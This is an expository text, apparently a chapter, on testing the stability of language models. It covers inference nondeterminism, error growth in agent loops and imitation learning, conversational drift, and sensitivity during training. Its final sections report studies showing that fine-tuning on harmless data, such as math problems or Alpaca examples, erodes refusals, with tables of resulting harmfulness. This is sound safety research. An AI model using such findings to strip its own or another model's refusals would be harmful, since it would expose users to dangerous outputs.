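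The most direct remedy is to make each sum independent of the batch size. Thinking Machines wrote batch-invariant operations for normalization, matrix multiplication and attention. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different completions with the standard operations, but identical completions with the new ones. In a speed test, the new version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, adopted the approach.

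Alternatively, higher precision reduces the differences without eliminating them. Yuan and colleagues store the weights in 16 bits but calculate in 32. Fewer than 3.4% of texts diverged with this method, which used 34% less memory than full 32-bit inference.

Even with greedy decoding, a model's output can change with batch size. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding in a standard serving program. In a batch of 8 copies, the output diverged from the single run's output at the 58th token. In batches of 32 and 128, it matched the single run.

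A paired run of a language model should use the same batch layout, hardware and precision for both copies. It also needs a control pair with no perturbation, to show how much divergence the computing system causes by itself. Batch-invariant operations can make the control pair match exactly, but they don't make the model less sensitive to a real change in its input. In a chaotic loop, a rounding difference between two types of processor would still grow at the rate given by the Lyapunov exponent.

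## Testing conversations and agent loops

When a model's output becomes part of its next input, two runs receive different inputs after the perturbation. A customer replies to what the support agent wrote, and a coding agent reads the files it has edited. This feedback can correct an error or compound it. If the support agent misreads an order number, it may detect the mismatch at the next database lookup, or it may refund the wrong order and continue from there.

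### The simplest case

Let dₜ be the distance after t turns between a run and the run it should have matched. Suppose each turn multiplies the existing deviation by at most a and adds a new error of at most b:

dₜ₊₁ ≤ a·dₜ + b

This has the same form as the earlier bound for two slightly different maps, so if the run starts with no deviation,

dₜ ≤ b(1 − aᵗ)/(1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.05, a deviation that starts at or below 0.05/(1 − 0.8) = 0.25 never exceeds that level, because there each turn removes 0.05 and adds 0.05 back. A deviation that starts above 0.25 moves towards it. With a = 1.05 and the same b, the formula becomes 1.05ᵗ − 1, which grows without limit.

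| Turns | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for a = 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Limit for a = 1.05 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 10.5 | 130.5 |

The factor a depends on the whole loop, so testing the model or its environment alone would not reveal it. Suppose the environment alone shrinks a deviation to 0.8 of its size each turn, but the model responds by adding back a quarter of the deviation. The loop's factor is then 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05. If the model instead removes 0.3 of the deviation, the factor is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

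### How imitation can destabilise a stable system

The strongest theory of this feedback comes from imitation learning, which trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) on an expert's recorded demonstrations. The 1.05ᴴ lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues, mentioned earlier, holds even when the environment and the expert are deterministic and smooth, and the environment is exponentially incrementally stable both alone and under the expert's control. The bound applies to a learner that doesn't know the environment's dynamics and can't practise in it or ask the expert for more help.

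The core of the construction is a pair of two-dimensional systems. Each multiplies the state by a matrix and adds the policy's action. For one choice of the construction's parameter, the first system's matrix has rows (1.2, 0.3) and (−0.3, 0.6), and the second's has rows (−0.95, 0.3) and (0, 0.6). Both systems are stable without any action. In each, the expert resets the first coordinate to zero and lets the second shrink to 0.6 times its value.

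In the informative demonstrations the first coordinate starts at zero, where the two experts act identically, cancelling the 0.3 by which the second coordinate would push the first. A learner has to copy this, but in the first system that push kept the first coordinate from growing. Without it, the first coordinate no longer depends on the second. If the learner's action also adds k times the first coordinate, each step multiplies deviations there by 1.2 + k in the first system and k − 0.95 in the second. Stability requires k to lie between −2.2 and −0.2 in the first system, and between −0.05 and 1.95 in the second. No k satisfies both, and the best compromise, k = −0.125, gives factors of 1.075 and −1.075, so deviations grow by 7.5% per step in either system.

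The deviation starts in another region of the state space, where the expert's action follows a curved function that a learner can only approximate from finitely many demonstrations. The approximation error pushes the first coordinate slightly away from zero, and the loop amplifies that deviation.

The bound covers every way of learning from the demonstrations alone, including offline reinforcement learning, provided the resulting policy is smooth, depends only on the current state, and adds either no randomness or randomness that is the same in every state. For a broader class of smooth random policies, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a weaker result, in which the error either grows exponentially or shrinks more slowly with extra data than the error on the demonstrations does. If the environment may be unstable without control, the worst-case error grows like 2ᴴ for any policy, even one that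 uses the whole history.

In simulations of the stable construction, the error in operation rose during training while the error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions did better than every learned policy because they don't respond to the deviation and the environment was stable by itself.

### Chunks of actions and noisy demonstrations

The bound can fail for a policy that doesn't meet the three restrictions. Suppose a one-dimensional system multiplies its state by either 1.1 or −1.1 at each step, and the learner doesn't know which. A policy that alternates between adding −1.1 times the state and adding 1.1 times the state cancels the deviation within two steps in either case. If the first guess is wrong, the deviation grows to 2.2 times its size before the second step cancels it.

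A more practical remedy from robotics is action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions from one observation and executes them all before observing again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves that sufficiently long chunks restore exponential incremental stability if the environment is stable by itself. The proof also requires the policy to be stable in the model of the environment implicit in its plans, though that model may be wrong.

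The exponential bound shows why. Suppose two runs are d apart when a chunk begins, and the constants C and ρ hold for both the real environment and the planned one. If the policy has Lipschitz constant L, the two runs' k-th planned actions differ by at most LCρᵏ⁻¹d. After a chunk of ℓ steps, the distance between the runs is at most

(Cρˡ + ℓLC²ρˡ⁻¹)·d

where the exponent l stands for the chunk length ℓ. With C = L = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the factor in brackets is 1.8 for single actions and 1.45 for chunks of ten, but 0.95 for chunks of thirteen and 0.30 for chunks of twenty. The policy's reactions can no longer outpace the environment's own decay.

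Predicting a chunk but executing only its first action does not give this protection. In a difficult simulated task where a robot hangs up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate. But chunking failed badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is unstable without feedback.

For unstable environments, the same paper proposes adding random noise to the expert's actions in some demonstrations, but recording the actions the expert intended. The data then show how the expert recovers. In the pair of systems above, any push to the first coordinate would immediately reveal which system the learner faces. With noise in half the demonstrations, the squared error in operation grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, if everything is smooth and the expert's own loop is stable. The undisturbed half matters because noise shifts the expert away from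 its normal path, which leaves an error that additional noisy data can't remove. Recording the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones ruined performance on HalfCheetah.

It is doubtful that real tasks satisfy the assumption behind chunking. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) disturbed one action at many states in twelve simulated manipulation tasks and fitted the growth rate of the resulting deviation, usually over 24 steps. Most rates were too small or too uncertain to classify as growth or decay, but among the rest, growth was more common. In three of the tasks, the median rate along demonstrations was between 0.009 and 0.017 per step, or growth of 24% to 50% over 24 steps. Letting the policy replan at every step seldom turned growth into clear decay.

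Making fewer decisions can't fully explain why chunking helps. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) tested policies that choose a new action at every step but from an old observation, and they performed about as well as chunked ones. The paper proves a worst-case growth of 2ᴴ for policies that use only the current state, and an upper bound that grows like (k + 1)^(H/k) for chunks of k actions. For H = 100 and k = 10, these are about 10³⁰ and 3 × 10¹⁰, so the bound for chunked policies is far smaller but still exponential in H.

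### What carries over to text

The exponential lower bound does not apply to choosing tokens. A model can match an expert's token exactly, and if it differs with probability at most 0.0001 at each step along the expert's text, the chance of any difference in 1,000 tokens is at most 10%. The expected error over the whole text therefore grows at most polynomially with its length. A model cannot match a continuous action exactly in this way. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner can approximate a function to an average error of 1/n from n examples and still be slightly wrong almost everywhere. Rounding a robot's actions to a grid of tokens doesn't help, because the rounding error can also compound.

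The guarantee for tokens limits how often a model leaves the expert's path, but it doesn't show that the model returns. A paired test can check this by deliberately putting one run off the path, where the demonstrations may contain no guidance. These theorems also don't cover models trained in their environment through reinforcement learning.

In conversations and agent loops, stability is still a property of the model and its environment together, and a low error on recorded transcripts may not predict it. The remedies transfer less directly. An agent that issues ten commands before reading any results is chunking its actions, but chunking helps only if the environment shrinks errors by itself, and a wrong line in a file stays there until somebody changes it. Training on transcripts in which someone introduces a mistake and an expert repairs it seems closer to the noisy demonstrations, although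 neither theorem covers it.

### Repeated rewriting

The simplest text loop gives a model its own last output and the same instruction each time. Tacheny ran two such loops with deepseek-r1:8b at temperature 0.8 for 50 iterations, starting each from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." One prompt asked for a slightly more fluent paraphrase, and the other asked the model to summarise the text and negate its main idea. The paper reports one trajectory for each prompt.

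The measurements use sentence embeddings, with similarity rescaled to agree with human ratings. In the paraphrase loop, similarity between consecutive sentences was 0.82 to 0.95, and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75. In the negation loop, similarity between consecutive sentences was mostly 0.2 to 0.6, and similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2.

Tacheny then searched for clusters, stretches of the run in which consecutive sentences had a similarity of at least 0.8 and every sentence was within a set distance of the cluster's centre. The search allowed up to two violations in a row. The paraphrase loop produced five clusters when the distance was set to 0.1, two at 0.2 and one at 0.3. The negation loop produced none at any setting. Tacheny calls the negation loop exploratory and the paraphrase loop contractive, and describes these characterisations as "observational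 rather than analytical".

"Contractive" here means that a single run settles down, not that two runs approach each other. A perfect paraphraser would keep a sentence about music and a sentence about bridges as far apart in meaning as they began, however many times it rewrote them. An incrementally stable loop would have to make their meanings converge, which would defeat the purpose of paraphrasing.

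The labels also vary between studies. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) worked mainly with gpt-4o-mini and classed paraphrasing loops as two-step cycles and loops that summarise with negation as absorbing. Wang and colleagues had earlier found two-step cycles in repeated paraphrasing too. A loop that alternates between two wordings can look settled or oscillating, depending on how finely the researcher groups the sentences.

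Conversations between models may settle too. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies moved towards a region of embedding space characteristic of that model. Selected debates repeated with three random seeds ended in similar places. When different models debated, Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own style, whereas GPT-4.1 nano readily adapted to its partners.

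One of their statistics is weaker evidence than it appears. For each model, they divide the average squared distance between its endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the spread of its own endpoints, and treat a score above 1 as a sign of separation. But that average equals the sum of the two spreads plus the squared distance between the centres, so the score exceeds 1 whenever the other model's endpoints vary at all. Two identical clouds of points score 2, and the published scores run from 1.50 to 4.08. The plotted trajectories and the repeated seeds are better evidence of model-specific regions.

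### Does drift reach an equilibrium?

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model moves steadily away from its instructions as a conversation gets longer. At each turn they gave the test model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, the same conversation history, and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence Dₜ between the two models' next-token probabilities. In one task, the model had to keep rewriting a passage as three bullet points in an academic tone while a user asked for a more conversational style and personal anecdotes. In the other, models played customers of an airline or a shop.

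The divergence fluctuated without growing steadily. Dongre and colleagues explain this with a recurrence:

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Here g is a systematic tendency, ηₜ is noise no larger than ε, and δₜ is the effect of a reminder. If g pulls large divergences back, Dₜ approaches an equilibrium D*, and they derive

|Dₜ − D*| ≤ λᵗ|D₀ − D*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ)

where λ is below 1 and δ̄ is the average effect of the reminders. They call this an "interpretive bound" and don't claim that it describes all models. It can't hold literally in the case of strong reminders. When δ̄ exceeds ε, the right side eventually becomes negative, which an absolute value can't be.

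The data give only weak support for a restoring force. Dongre and colleagues fitted the line Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ and took a negative slope b as evidence of one. Independent random readings around a fixed average would also give a slope of −1, because an unusually high reading is usually followed by a lower one. Three of the six fitted slopes are within 0.05 of −1. Another, for LLaMA-3.1-8B with reminders, is −2.44. With that slope, a deviation of 1 from equilibrium would become −1.44 and then about 2.1, so the equilibrium would be unstable.

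Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 seems to have improved the simulated customers' behaviour. It lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12% in all three models, and scores from a judging model rose by 0.47 to 0.74 points on a five-point scale. With reminders in the rewriting task, the estimated equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for LLaMA-3.1-8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for LLaMA-3.1-70B.

A model can be unstable even if its divergence from GPT-4.1 stays constant. At each turn, Dₜ measures how differently the two models would continue the same history. Two conversations with the same model could therefore keep moving apart while Dₜ stayed constant in each.

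### A protocol for paired conversations

Testing whether a perturbation fades requires running the conversation with and without it. For the refund agent described earlier, a test might go as follows.

1. Choose 50 opening messages and make a second version of each with one synonym swapped.
2. Run each version 20 times against the same simulated customer, with a fresh copy of the database each time. Match the random seeds, hardware and batch layout across versions.
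3. Record the refund decision and the database at turns fixed in advance, such as 2, 5 and 10.
4. For each opening, compare the disagreement between the two versions with the disagreement among repeats of the same version.
5. Before using embedding distance as a substitute for the decision, label a sample of conversations by hand and check that larger distances go with different decisions.

The choice of customer determines which loop the test measures. If the customer's messages are scripted, the customer can't respond to what the agent does, even to correct it. A simulated customer can respond but may itself drift. Ko and Geiping's debates also suggest that a different partner could change the result, so the finding applies to the agent and customer tested.

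Matching the seeds of two runs works only until their first different token. After that, the same random numbers are used to choose from different lists of candidates, and the runs may differ as much as two unrelated samples. Paired runs show when the outputs separate, but repeated runs are needed to tell whether the perturbation changed the range of outcomes.

Kaplanski's experiments show how large the effect of sampling can be. He inserted text into 30-step loops and grouped the endpoints by their embeddings. When he inserted 400 tokens written to fit the conversation, the largest dose, loops that kept adding to a transcript ended in a different group from the undisturbed run in 67% of cases. Two undisturbed runs ended in different groups in about 35% of cases, so the inserted text accounted for about 32 percentage points.

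Even this subtraction can miss a real change. Suppose the agent approves 60% of refunds after the original message and 100% after the altered one. Two original runs disagree 48% of the time, but an original and an altered run disagree only 40% of the time. Subtracting gives −8 points, as if the perturbation had made the agent more consistent. A better measure is twice the disagreement between versions, minus the disagreement within each:

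2 × 0.40 − 0.48 − 0 = 0.32

For exact frequencies, this equals the sum of the squared differences in how often each outcome occurs, so it is zero only if the frequencies are the same. It should be computed for each opening before averaging, because a synonym might raise approvals in some conversations and lower them in others, and these effects could cancel out. Small samples are still a problem because, even with 100 independent comparisons in each group, a rise in disagreement from 35% to 45% is only about one and a half standard errors. Repeating one opening twenty times also doesn't show how results vary across different openings.

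The horizon can bias the result in either direction. In the simplest case above, a loop with factor 0.8 and one with factor 1.05 have limits of 0.17 and 0.28 after five turns, a difference that noise could easily hide. Goyal found the opposite bias in robots, where most growth came early and short windows overestimated the long-run rate. After 30 steps in some of Kaplanski's loops, 2,000 inserted tokens seemed to have a less lasting effect than 1,500, but most of that difference disappeared when he extended the runs to 80 steps.

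A loop with limited memory can look stable because the perturbation drops out of memory. When Kaplanski's loops kept only the last 12,000 characters, at most about 36% of runs both left their original group after the insertion and were outside it at the end. With the full history, this share reached 75% to 80% for insertions of 1,500 tokens or more. A loop that replaces the whole text at each step can instead look unstable, because the run changes by definition if the experimenter's text overwrites the state. When Kaplanski showed the model the text but kept the model's own output as the next state, switching fell from nearly 100% to between 12% and 32%.

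Embedding distance is the easiest measurement to misread, because replies with opposite decisions may have similar embeddings. The result also depends on which text is embedded. Kaplanski found that, with limited memory and 400 inserted tokens, 16% of runs stayed in their new group when he embedded the recent transcript, but 27% did when he embedded only the last reply. To check the measurement, one can repeatedly draw two pairs of conversations from the hand-labelled sample, one pair with different decisions and one with the same decision, and count how often the first pair is further apart. If this happens only about half the time, the distance carries no information about refunds. Even a distance that separates decisions well on average can miss a rare failure, so the test should use the database's record of the decision where there is one.

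## Testing whether further training changes behaviour

In a conversation, the model's weights stay fixed. When a developer trains the model further, say on a shop's customer-service records, the weights become the state. "Stable" can then mean that two slightly different copies end up alike after training on the same data, that changing some of the data doesn't change the result, or that the trained model still refuses what it refused before.

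Plain incremental stability applies only to two copies of the model that train on the same data in the same order. If the copies train on different data, the map differs at each training step, so the bound for changed maps applies to the distance between them. Comparing the model before and after training measures how far one trajectory has moved, which incremental stability does not limit.

### Two runs that agree and both forget

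Suppose the model has a single weight w, and the new data give the loss (a/2)(w − w*)², which is smallest at w*. One step of gradient descent with step size η gives

w⁺ − w* = (1 − ηa)(w − w*)

With ηa = 0.1, each step removes 10% of the distance to the new optimum w*. The gap between two runs shrinks at the same rate, because w* cancels when we subtract one run from the other. After 20 steps, about 12% (0.9²⁰) of the gap remains, but each run has moved 88% of the way to w*.

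Suppose w* is 0, two copies start at w = 10 and w = 11, and the model refuses dangerous requests as long as w is above 5.

| Steps | 0 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 10 | 5.90 | 4.78 | 4.30 | 1.22 |
| Second copy | 11 | 6.50 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 1.34 |
| Gap | 1 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.12 |

The two copies match on refusals after every step except the seventh. This training would score as very stable on a paired test, even though neither copy refuses anything by the end. Contraction also makes the loss of refusals reliable, so even a checkpoint that started at 1,000 would stop refusing after 51 steps.

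If different data move one run's optimum from 0 to 0.5, the runs end up 0.5 apart. The two maps differ by 0.05, so the changed-map bound gives the same distance, 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5.

Real models have many weights, and the new loss may be flat in some directions. If refusals depend on a weight that doesn't affect the new loss, training preserves them, but it also preserves any difference in that weight between the two copies. Training that contracts in every direction can preserve refusals only if the model also refuses at the new optimum, for example because the training data include refusals.

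### Algorithmic stability and generalisation

Learning theorists have studied the effects of changing the training data under the name *algorithmic stability*. In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) use a version due to Bousquet and Elisseeff. A training algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if replacing one example in any dataset changes the resulting model's expected loss on any given example by at most ε.

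This stability limits overfitting. Replacing one training example with a fresh one and retraining changes the loss on the old example by at most ε. The retrained model was not trained on the old example, so training loss and test loss differ by at most ε on average.

To find ε, Hardt and colleagues track the distance between the two runs' weights. Each step of stochastic gradient descent uses one of the n examples, and with probability 1/n it draws the one that differs between the datasets. If no gradient is longer than L and the step size is α, a step on that example adds at most 2αL to the distance. When the step uses an example the datasets share, both runs apply the same update, which multiplies the distance by at most a factor that depends on the shape of the loss. In the table, β is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient and γ > 0 is a lower limit on the curvature.

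| Loss | Largest factor per step |
|---|---|
| Any smooth loss | 1 + αβ |
| Convex, with α ≤ 2/β | 1 |
| Strongly convex, with α ≤ 2/(β + γ) | 1 − αβγ/(β + γ) |

For a convex loss, ε is at most 2L²/n times the sum of all the step sizes. With L = 1, 10,000 examples and 50,000 steps of size 0.01, this bound is 0.1, and it grows with further training. For a strongly convex loss, the updates contract, so ε stays within a fixed bound however long training lasts.

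Neural networks have non-convex losses, so only the top row applies. With α = 0.01 and β = 10, the factor is 1.1, which allows 117-fold growth in 50 steps. Hardt and colleagues get a useful bound by shrinking the step size over time and using the fact that the two runs are identical until they reach the changed example. The probability of reaching it within m steps is at most m/n, so with n = 10,000 examples, at least 90% of pairs are still identical after 1,000 steps, when the steps are smaller. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) addresses the same question for optimisers that also use past gradients.

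Kozachkov, Wensing and Slotine (2022), in *Generalization in Supervised Learning Through Riemannian Contraction*, replace convexity with contraction. Suppose that training in continuous time contracts at rate λ in some metric, and that no single example contributes more than ξ to the velocity of the weights. Then

ε ≤ χLC·e^(−λt) + 2χLξ/(λn)

Here C bounds the initial distance between the runs, L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the weights, and χ is the factor introduced by converting the metric to ordinary distance. The proof treats the changed example as a lasting disturbance. Replacing one of n examples changes the velocity by at most 2ξ/n, and a contracting system keeps the resulting distance between weights below χ/λ times that. Multiplying by L converts this distance into a difference in loss. With χ = L = ξ = 1, λ = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, the lasting term is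 0.002. Running the same dynamics faster doesn't reduce it, because λ and ξ grow by the same factor.

The loss doesn't have to be convex for this theorem, but a multilayer network can't satisfy its condition over the whole weight space. If a network and a copy with two hidden neurons swapped are both trained by gradient descent on the full dataset, they continue to differ only by that swap. If training contracted, they would also have to converge to the same weights, which is possible only if the two neurons become identical. The same holds for every pair of neurons in a layer, so all the neurons in that layer would become identical. Training that produces a useful network can therefore contract at most within a region around one solution, a case that Kozachkov and colleagues also treat.

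Good generalisation also does not show whether a model has kept its earlier behaviour. The single-weight model may do as well on new customer-service records as on those in its training data, even if it no longer refuses requests it used to refuse.

### Perturbing a checkpoint during pre-training

In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026), Liu, Xie and colleagues tested plain incremental stability in language models. Like Kwok and colleagues, they perturbed one copy of a checkpoint and trained both copies on the same batches in the same order, but they also perturbed the optimiser's memory.

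The optimiser is AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every weight. Leaving out a correction that matters mainly in early steps, one update with gradient g is

m⁺ = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v⁺ = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
θ⁺ = (1 − ηκ)θ − η·m⁺/(√v⁺ + ε)

The first moment m sets the direction of the step and the second moment v scales it. The weights θ also decay slightly at a rate set by κ. Training takes different next steps from two checkpoints with identical weights but different m or v, so the state has to be (θ, m, v). A difference in the weights changes the gradient, which changes m and v and therefore later steps. Where v is small, dividing by its square root magnifies the difference.

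Ordinary distance doesn't suit this state because multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies m by 10 and v by 100 but barely changes the steps. Liu and colleagues therefore add up the squared relative differences in the weights, the next update and the scaling that comes from v, counting all three equally.

Liu and colleagues use this distance to compute a sensitivity score. They start with a tiny random change in the weights, apply the derivative of the AdamW step to it, rescale the result and repeat. For the small model, they do three rounds of this on a single batch, and the score is a third of the logarithm of the last round's growth factor. They use the score to rank checkpoints and say that it is neither a Lyapunov exponent nor a contraction certificate.

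The small model has 76.8 million parameters and trained for 5,000 steps. Its score was highest at step 2,000 (1.116) and lowest at step 4,000 (0.163). At step 2,000, Liu and colleagues changed the weights by 10⁻⁵ of their size. After 200 more steps, the original and changed copies disagreed on 35.7% of top predictions and 16.2% of benchmark answers, and only 0.8% of texts generated with greedy decoding were identical. Their validation losses were nearly the same. On 200 questions from PIQA, a test of physical common sense, 28 answers changed while accuracy stayed at 56.0%. The same perturbation at step 4,000 changed no answers.

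The contrast lasted. After 1,000 steps, the copies compared as follows.

| | Perturbed at step 2,000 | Perturbed at step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative distance between weights | 0.39–0.40 | below 0.015 |
| Top predictions that differ | about 27% | 1–1.5% |
| Identical greedy generations | 0% | 75% |
| Identical benchmark answers | 87% | 99% |

Most of these changes swap two almost equally likely tokens, which barely affects the average loss. On a benchmark, newly right and newly wrong answers cancel out. Good performance can also hide other kinds of fragility. In reinforcement learning, *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that one spike in the learning rate permanently ruined training with one algorithm but not with two others that had performed about as well until then.

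Perturbing m or v had about as much effect as perturbing the weights. For the weights and m, the size of the perturbation made little difference between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, because the distance had already levelled off when it was measured.

Changing the batch order separated the runs at every checkpoint. The relative distance between their updates was about 1.43, close to √2, the value for two unrelated directions of equal length. Validation losses differed by about 0.5, compared with at most 0.06 after a perturbation of the state. Comparing models fine-tuned on two datasets therefore requires a control in which only the data order differs. Without one, ordinary variation between runs could be mistaken for an effect of the data.

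### How much of the sensitivity is the learning rate?

Two more training runs with different random seeds also had sensitive and insensitive checkpoints. Across the three seeds, updates from the sensitive checkpoint separated 11 to 46 times as far as updates from the insensitive one. But the insensitive checkpoints all came late in training, when the learning rate was low. Under the published schedule, the learning rate was 3.7 times as high at step 2,000 as at step 4,000.

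Liu and colleagues examined this explanation. Over ten checkpoints of one run, the final distance between updates correlated more strongly with the learning rate (0.984) than with the sensitivity score (0.640). The same was true of the rate at which the distance grew (0.872 and 0.731). Adding the score to simpler measurements did not consistently improve predictions for a training run left out of the fit. Much of the difference between the two checkpoints may therefore come from the size of the training steps.

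The effect was much smaller in OLMo-1B, an open model with 1.485 billion parameters that Liu and colleagues trained for another 2,000 steps. On average, the copies disagreed on 2.3% of top predictions after both 200 and 1,000 steps. Between 0.2% and 1.5% of answers changed, depending on the benchmark. About a third of the generated texts still differed. The peak learning rate was one fortieth of the small model's, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models are less sensitive.

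Liu and colleagues also tried to stabilise training. In the intervals after high-scoring checkpoints, their method lowers the learning rate, damps m, slows changes in v and caps the size of each update. For comparison, they applied the same treatment after the checkpoints with the largest gradients. The table gives the results 200 steps after a 10⁻⁵ weight perturbation at step 2,000.

| | Ordinary AdamW | Timed by sensitivity | Timed by gradient size |
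|---|---|---|---|
| Top predictions that differ | 35.7% | 0.83% | 0.76% |
| Benchmark answers that differ | 16.2% | 0.07% | 0.13% |
| Identical generations | 0.8% | 88.3% | 80.5% |
| Validation loss of the full run | 3.919 | 4.030 | 4.028 |

The loss rose by 0.11, or about 12% higher perplexity. Stronger damping brought the copies even closer but raised the loss to 4.143. Some increase in loss is to be expected, since a model that stops learning altogether no longer amplifies anything. Choosing intervals by gradient size worked almost as well, so the timing mattered less than the damping.

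### From changed weights to changed outputs

Whether fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour depends on how sensitive its outputs are to the change in weights. As with a certified classifier, the top prediction stays the same if the scores move too little to close the margin between the top two. How far the scores move depends on both the size and direction of the weight change.

The *Fisher information matrix* F describes this dependence for small changes. It is an average, over prompts and the model's own responses, of the outer product ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the response's log-probability with respect to the weights. For a small weight change δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new output distributions is approximately

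½·δᵀFδ

Suppose F has eigenvalue 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. Moving the weights by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.5 along the first direction and 0.00005 along the second. A limit on how far the weights move therefore preserves behaviour only if it is small enough for the most sensitive direction.

Training on harmless data often weakens refusals. This is surprising if only a few directions affect refusals, because a random direction in a space of 3 billion weights has, on average, one thirty-millionth of its squared length in any given set of 100 directions.

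### Curvature and drift into sensitive directions

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that a fine-tuning run can start out at right angles to the sensitive directions and then bend towards them. A model with two weights shows how. Let s be the weight that refusals depend on, let u be another weight, start both at zero, and let the fine-tuning loss be

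−u − k·u·s

At the start, the gradient pushes only u. As u grows, however, the second term begins to push s. After a short time t, u is about t and s is about kt²/2. If the loss of alignment is ½λs², it is then about λk²t⁴/8. With k = 0.1 and λ = 100, this gives:

| Time t | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift s | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Loss of alignment | 0.008 | 0.125 | 2 |

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, so a smooth process can look like a sudden failure.

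The general theorem requires F, computed for the safe behaviour, to have a few large eigenvalues and little else. The initial fine-tuning gradient must have a component of at most ε in those sensitive directions. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss must also accelerate the weights into them with strength at least γ, measured in units weighted by F. The weighted drift after time t is then at least

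γt²/2 − εt − O(t³)

for small enough t. In the two-weight model, γ is 1 and ε is 0. Since the loss of alignment grows with the square of the drift, it grows at least like t⁴. If the initial gradient already points partly into the sensitive directions, the drift grows in proportion to t and the damage in proportion to t², so it starts sooner.

The result applies to continuous gradient descent near the starting weights. Its main form assumes that the aligned model matches the ideal responses exactly, though an appendix relaxes this. It provides only a lower bound for the beginning of training. Springer and colleagues describe the degradation as inevitable under these conditions, but they don't measure γ in a language model because that would take too much computation. Their experiments therefore don't show how often the conditions hold, and they don't test the t⁴ law.

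The experiments do test two related points. Springer and colleagues estimated F from 100 safe responses and found that its eigenvalues fall off sharply. The estimation method guarantees part of this drop, since an average of 100 outer products has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. They then computed an overlap score, δᵀFδ, for the final weight change after a random projection to fewer dimensions, and compared it with harmfulness. A judging model rated responses to 520 dangerous requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. LoRA, in the table, freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them.

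| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

The overlap score mostly separated the benign datasets from the harmful ones with full fine-tuning, but it didn't separate them clearly with LoRA. The benign datasets had low overlap, so the score also doesn't explain why training on 100 mathematics problems made Qwen almost as harmful as training on bad medical advice did. In two of the LoRA cases, Llama's harmfulness didn't rise.

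### Where refusals break

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of the network responsible. They started from two instruction-tuned models, gave some copies extra training on refusals, and then fine-tuned all of them on harmless examples from the Alpaca instruction dataset. Full fine-tuning took only 25 steps, with five passes over 100 examples in batches of 20. The table gives the percentage of dangerous requests that led to an unsafe answer.

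| Model | Extra refusal examples | Before | 100 examples, full | 5,000, full | 100, LoRA | 5,000, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 256 | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10,000 | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 256 | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
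| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

Full fine-tuning damaged the models in other ways too. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The LoRA results are better evidence that refusals are especially fragile. After 5,000 examples with LoRA, Llama had lost only about three points on MMLU, but its rate of unsafe answers had risen from 6.2% to 44.8%.

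Earlier researchers attributed unsafe behaviour after further training to a minority of training examples whose gradients conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to pick the 100 examples with the least conflict, but after training on them, Llama still gave unsafe answers to between 53% and 71% of the requests.

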